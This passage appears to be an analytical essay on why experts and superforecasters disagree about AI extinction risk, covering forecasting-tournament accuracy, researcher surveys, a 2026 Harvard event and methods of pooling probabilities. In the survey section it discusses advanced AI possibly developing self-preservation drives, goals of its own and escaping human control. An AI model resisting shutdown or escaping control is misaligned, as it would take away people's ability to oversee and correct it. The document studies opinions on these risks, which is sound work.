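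Experts and superforecasters now agree closely about when AI will match skilled professionals at nearly all mental work. The median forecast in both groups is an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree such AI exists before 2100. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. But about 70% of superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts.

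A person can become convinced that AI will be more powerful and arrive sooner than they had expected without becoming more afraid of it. The LEAP panel answered before the summer's incidents and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so its answers can't show how either affected the panel's views.

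## Weighing forecasters and combining their numbers

A forecaster who has worked through the arguments still has to decide how much weight to give people who reached different answers. Some know more about AI, and others have better forecasting records. Even a forecaster who trusts both groups equally can arrive at an estimate of 10% or one below 2%, depending on how they average the groups' estimates.

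### How the 2022 forecasts turned out

Superforecasters and experts answered the same questions in the XPT, a 2022 forecasting tournament. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the forecasts with the results. The questions covered AI progress, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons.

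Superforecasters did about as well as experts who were answering questions in their own fields. Among them, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, roughly the distance from the middle of a class to its bottom 3%.

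Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. The table shows the probability each group gave to what AI systems achieved.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
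| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But all four results mostly reflect one surprise, that language models improved faster than people expected. A fair combined ratio is therefore probably closer to that of a single result than to the product of all four, which is about 65 and would be a strong reason to prefer the experts on AI.

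Experts on climate technology were less accurate than superforecasters because they expected faster change. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Two questions don't establish a pattern, and what holds for climate specialists may not hold for AI specialists. Still, the results fit the suspicion that specialists expect too much of the technology they study, a bias that would have brought AI specialists' forecasts closer to the truth.

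AI experts' forecasts deserve more weight on how soon AI will reach a particular ability. But experts don't necessarily know better what happens afterward, since that also depends on governments, armies and how hard it is to kill people in remote places. The superforecasters' low combined estimate for Carlsmith's six steps came mostly from questions of this second kind.

### Why a short record tells us little about 2100

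The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters who were more accurate on short-term questions gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so adopting the estimates of the best short-term forecasters would not settle the disagreement.

Forecasters can score well without much insight. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to predict that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Someone who always predicts that nothing dramatic will happen scores well in most years, including the years leading up to a catastrophe.

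These forecasts also cover a much longer period than the usual tests of forecasting skill. Rosenberg and colleagues mention a large comparison of superforecasters with other people in which the average question stayed open for 214 days. The period from 2023 to 2100 is roughly 130 times as long. Tetlock and others have found that experts can beat simple extrapolation over 25 years on some kinds of questions, though they are much less accurate than over two years. So forecasters can keep some skill beyond a few years, but nobody knows how much they have over 77 years.

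Forecasters may also become less careful when nobody will check their answers in time to embarrass them. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest this as a reason four months of discussion in the XPT changed so few minds. The lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had weighed evidence as Bayes' rule requires, but less so if they were looking for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Participants who argued most strongly that AI is dangerous gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

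This counts somewhat against the concerned side. But someone who sincerely expects the danger to arrive with superintelligence in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100, so the pattern doesn't have to come from bias. The bias explanation also applies to skeptics, since one who puts the risk at one in a billion is equally safe from embarrassment.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would be further evidence that the experts predicted the speed of AI progress better, but it would not show whether AGI is dangerous.

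### Understanding without agreement

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the two sides disagreed. At the end of the adversarial collaboration, Rosenberg and colleagues asked all participants for the three best arguments on each side, and each group described the other's case much as the other group did. The skeptics knew that their opponents considered alignment a hard technical problem and thought companies had reasons to be careless. The concerned participants knew that the skeptics distrusted theoretical arguments and thought killing everyone would be very difficult. Blake, a skeptic, even imitated the other side's irritation at the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

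The skeptics argued that 2100 is too soon for AI capable of causing extinction, but that argument is missing from the researchers' list of those that concerned participants credited to them. The omission is notable because timing was one of the main differences between the groups. Some participants also complained that the other side still misunderstood them. But seven of the eleven skeptics and six of the eleven concerned participants were satisfied with the other group, and better summaries seem unlikely to have closed a more than 160-fold gap.

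Who people trusted seems to have mattered more. The table shows each group's median answers to two questions about other people changing their minds by 2030. The groups started with medians of 25% and 0.1%.

| Event by 2030 | Chance of it (concerned / skeptics) | Forecast of catastrophe if it happens | Forecast if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | 16.7% / 0.02% |
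| At least three of five leading alignment researchers halve their estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | 32.4% / 0.1% |

The five researchers were Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah. If three of them became much less worried, the median concerned participant would too, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered wouldn't change their forecasts. One skeptic said these researchers "seem to think very differently to me" and hadn't been convincing so far. The skeptics' median forecast would rise tenfold if superforecasters became worried.

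The comparison is a little unfair to the skeptics, because the second question covers only researchers becoming less worried. A skeptic who already considers those researchers too worried learns little from that change. A better question would have been how skeptics would respond if prominent AI researchers with low estimates raised their estimates.

Learning whether alignment researchers had halved their estimates would, on average, push the concerned and skeptical groups further apart. Riley, a concerned participant, started at 30%, and Claire, a skeptic, started at one in a billion. Both expected that the researchers would not halve their estimates. If they were right, Riley's estimate would rise to 33.8% and Claire's would not change.

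Trusting people who reason as you do can be sensible. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants mostly reasoned that if people they respected had changed their minds, those people must have learned something important. But if every superforecaster waits for the others to change their forecasts, the group's forecasts can stay the same even when each member has private doubts. Eleven forecasts from people who watch one another also provide less information than eleven independent ones.

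Robert Aumann proved that perfectly rational people who start with the same priors must reach the same final probabilities if those probabilities and their rationality are common knowledge. *Common knowledge* means that everyone knows these things, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* points out that the assumption of identical priors is the doubtful one. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could see one another's forecasts, but they began from very different reference classes, so their failure to agree doesn't show that any of them was irrational.

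Adversarial collaborations often end without a clear change in beliefs. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them and asked whether anyone's beliefs had shifted. About 34% described some change, 24% described none, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Some in the last group said the work had shown when each side's theory holds, which is useful even if nobody gives up a theory.

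### Whether skeptics just haven't read the arguments

People worried about AI risk often suspect that skeptical AI researchers don't know the research on AI safety. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at a leading machine-learning conference. The 111 who responded were mainly academics, with fewer from industry and AI safety.

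Their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool that users can control. They tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may develop its own drives and escape control. The table gives average agreement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

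| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
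| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The three groups nearly agreed about whether AI will develop a drive to preserve itself, but disagreed far more about whether people could switch it off anyway. However, the safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the fellowship program that funded the study.

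The camps also overlap. Of all respondents, 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought those risks were overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that a 2% risk deserves serious work and that people who say 50% are exaggerating.

Many respondents lacked the vocabulary of AI safety. Only 21% knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, while 63% had at most heard the name. People who knew it better were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Knowing the term is also different from accepting the idea. About half of the respondents expected self-preservation drives to emerge, a large part of what instrumental convergence predicts.

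Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement. The survey is weak evidence for this, because people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also ran a small experiment that avoided this problem by randomly assigning each respondent one of four short texts to read. Three warned about the dangers of technology, including one by Stuart Russell about alignment, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, and Field couldn't show that any text had an effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but weeks of study hardly changed the skeptics' views in the adversarial collaboration either.

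### An evening at Harvard

A public event at Harvard in March 2026 seemed to change more minds. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discussed the book for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist who raised common objections, and then took audience questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares 89 people's estimates, before and after the event, of the chance that AI causes extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies go largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

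| How much people already knew | Number | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

We should expect newcomers to an argument to change their estimates most, whether the argument is good or bad, because people who already know it have no reason to change theirs after hearing it again. The newcomers' larger shift therefore doesn't support a concerned reader's conclusion that people accept the argument once they hear it, or a skeptical reader's conclusion that it works best on people who haven't heard the replies. The drop among the experts came from two people.

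The audience was also unusual. Its median estimate before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range, while AI researchers gave a median of 5% to nearly the same question in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. People who go to hear an author discuss a book with that title are probably more worried than most, and the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies may have raised their answers further. No comparison group heard a skeptic, and people may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although they answered anonymously.

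Before the event, people who knew a lot about the subject gave estimates similar to those of people who knew little. This is weak evidence against the idea that knowledge leads to worry, because the group was self-selected.

### Which suspicions anyone has tested

Skeptics and concerned forecasters often give similar explanations for why the other side might be biased. Skeptics say that people who fear AI go into AI safety, where they mostly meet others who fear it. Concerned forecasters say that people who enjoy building AI go into industry, where it's uncomfortable to think the work could kill everyone. There is little evidence for either explanation.

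| Suspicion | Likely effect on estimates | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters haven't absorbed the case for concern | Too low | Mostly against: the skeptics studied it at length, summarized it well and hardly moved |
| AI researchers don't know safety research | Too low | Weak: a small correlation, and no clear effect from a short reading |
| People who expect catastrophe choose to work on AI safety | Too high | Untested here: a good test would follow people from before they joined the field |
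| Worried people overestimate how many others agree | Too high | Some support from the XPT |
| People follow their own group | Either | Some support: both groups expected to respond most to their peers |
| Jobs, money or status depend on a particular view | Either | Untested here |
| Some people are anxious or complacent by temperament | Either | Untested here |

Industry respondents in Field's survey were the most likely to call the risks overstated. This fits the suspicion that financial interests bias people's judgment, but these respondents may also have learned from working with real products how limited the systems are. An AI company can gain from alarm as well as reassurance, because a product that might cause human extinction sounds powerful.

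Much of the research on this disagreement comes from people close to the concerned side. A grantmaker worried about AI funded the adversarial collaboration, an AI safety fellowship funded Field, and Soares helped measure the effect of his own talk. All three projects produced results that were awkward for that side, which is somewhat reassuring. But skeptics have had little part in choosing the questions, and a study they designed might look harder at why people become worried.

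Suspicion of bias should matter most when a forecaster gives a number without reasons that others can examine. If someone has a financial reason to say that AI is safe, a reader can trust their unsupported number less and still check their arguments, since a biased person can make a sound argument.

### Averaging 0.12% and 20%

Suppose a reader finds the two groups in the adversarial collaboration equally credible and wants one number from their final medians. The ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds, by multiplying the two odds together and taking the square root. The odds are about 0.0012 and 0.25, so

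pooled odds = √(0.0012 × 0.25) ≈ 0.017

which is a probability of about 1.7%. Both methods treat the groups equally, yet one result is six times the other.

The arithmetic mean is right if one group has understood the world correctly and the reader has no idea which. The risk is then equally likely to be 0.12% or 20%, which makes 10% overall. The geometric mean is easier to defend if both groups have misjudged the same evidence by similar factors in opposite directions. The true odds would then be near the geometric mean of 1 to 830 and 1 to 4, which is about 1 to 58.

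The two methods also respond differently to new evidence. Suppose everyone sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of ten. With the geometric mean, the result is about 15% whether the reader averages first and then updates or lets each group update and then averages. With the arithmetic mean, averaging first gives 53% and updating first gives 36%. These results differ because the reader still weights the groups equally after the evidence arrives. The concerned group gave this evidence a higher probability in advance, so it has earned more weight, and adjusting the weights accordingly raises the 36% to 53%.

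The arithmetic mean seems to fit the AI debate better. The groups disagree more about their starting worldviews than about how to read particular facts, and those worldviews can't both be right. But the fit isn't perfect, because a concerned participant who says 20% has presumably already allowed for the chance that the skeptics are right. Few readers will trust both groups equally, and the weight they give each group matters as much as the method of averaging.

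| Weight on the concerned group | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| 25% | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 18.0% | 12.8% |

The arithmetic mean depends mostly on the high estimates, while the geometric mean is very sensitive to estimates near zero. If the skeptics' figure fell from 0.12% to one in a million, the arithmetic mean would barely change, but the geometric mean would drop from 1.7% to 0.05%. A single answer of zero, which is in effect Yann LeCun's, would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other answers.

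The median avoids both problems and has a good record on short-term questions. In the XPT, the median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. But for the 22 people in the adversarial collaboration, the final median is 2.2%, while the mean is 12%. The median is halfway between the forecasts of the most worried skeptic, at 2%, and the least worried concerned participant, at 2.4%. Those two forecasts determine the median only because the researchers recruited equal numbers of skeptics and concerned participants. With twice as many skeptics, the median would be some skeptic's forecast.

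*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), distinguishes experts who have judged the same evidence from experts who each bring new evidence. For the first group, Lohn describes logarithmic pooling, which with equal weights is the geometric mean of odds. For independent experts, the combined figure can fall outside the range of their answers. In Lohn's example, two experts put the chance of catastrophe at 15% and 20%, and the standard calculation combines these into 4.2%.

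That result follows from treating 50% as the starting point. An expert whose estimate is below 50% has then found evidence of safety, and two such findings together are more reassuring than one. If both experts had instead started at 1% and found separate reasons to go up to 15% and 20%, the same logic would give 81%. Combining independent forecasts properly requires knowing the prior behind them, and people who publish a p(doom) rarely give one. Both sides of this debate have also read many of the same essays and followed the same news, so treating their forecasts as independent would be a mistake.

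Averaging the groups' estimates usually means assuming that the truth lies between them. Ezra Karger, who helped run the XPT, warns in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that experts and accurate forecasters "might both be wrong". An average also doesn't show how much people disagree, since 10% could come from two camps at 0.12% and 20% or from 22 people who all say 10%.

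The choice of average hardly matters for some decisions. One skeptic wanted the same policy response to a 1% risk as to a 25% risk, and anyone who agrees would act the same way at 1.7% as at 10%.

### Keeping ignorance separate from chance

Lohn would rather not force everything into one probability. Imagine a six-sided die on which you have seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. You could reasonably give three different numbers for a star on the next roll:

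- **Belief, 1/6.** One of the six sides definitely has a star, and this is how far the evidence supports the outcome.
- **Plausibility, 4/6.** Only two sides definitely lack a star, so up to four could have one.
- **Probability, 1/3.** One of the three visible sides has a star, and you assume that the hidden sides are similar.

The gap between Belief and Plausibility represents the half of the die that you haven't seen. If you had seen every side, all three numbers would be the same. Lohn argues that most of our uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes from what we haven't seen. He suggests that policymakers ask experts not only for a probability, but also how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

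In the system Lohn uses, an expert divides 100% among evidence for catastrophe, evidence against it and ignorance. The probability of catastrophe is the first share divided by the sum of the first two. These shares could show that people with very different probabilities partly agree. Lohn uses the two groups' starting medians from the adversarial collaboration, 0.1% and 25%, to show what each group might have meant.

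| | Evidence for (Belief) | Evidence against | Ignorance | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 50.05% | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 99.85% | 25% |

With these shares, the groups agree exactly on how strong the case for catastrophe is and disagree only about the case against it. Nobody asked the participants for the shares, so these are only one possibility. The concerned group might equally have meant 25% support for catastrophe, 75% against and no ignorance. Lohn thinks the groups' actual arguments point to different levels of Belief, because the concerned participants cited extinctions caused by more intelligent species and the skeptics cited how slowly the world usually changes.

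The extra questions show what a forecaster's number is based on. Someone who says 25% because they know almost nothing should respond to new evidence very differently from someone who says 25% after weighing a lot of it. The questions would also help with the dispute over the burden of proof, since a skeptic would have to say how much of a low estimate comes from evidence of safety and how much from a lack of evidence of danger.

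But experts would be guessing at these shares just as they guess at probabilities, as Lohn acknowledges, and the rules for combining them can give odd results. If the two independent experts in the earlier example, at 15% and 20%, each mean that the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 32% and its Plausibility is 100%. If each means that the rest is evidence of safety, the result depends on which of two standard rules the analyst uses. One counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The other gives 4% for both.

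A range can also be too wide to guide a decision. In the table, the concerned group's range runs from 0.05% to 99.85%. Almost any threshold a government might set for delaying a new system falls inside that range, so the government would still need a single probability or a rule about which end to act on.
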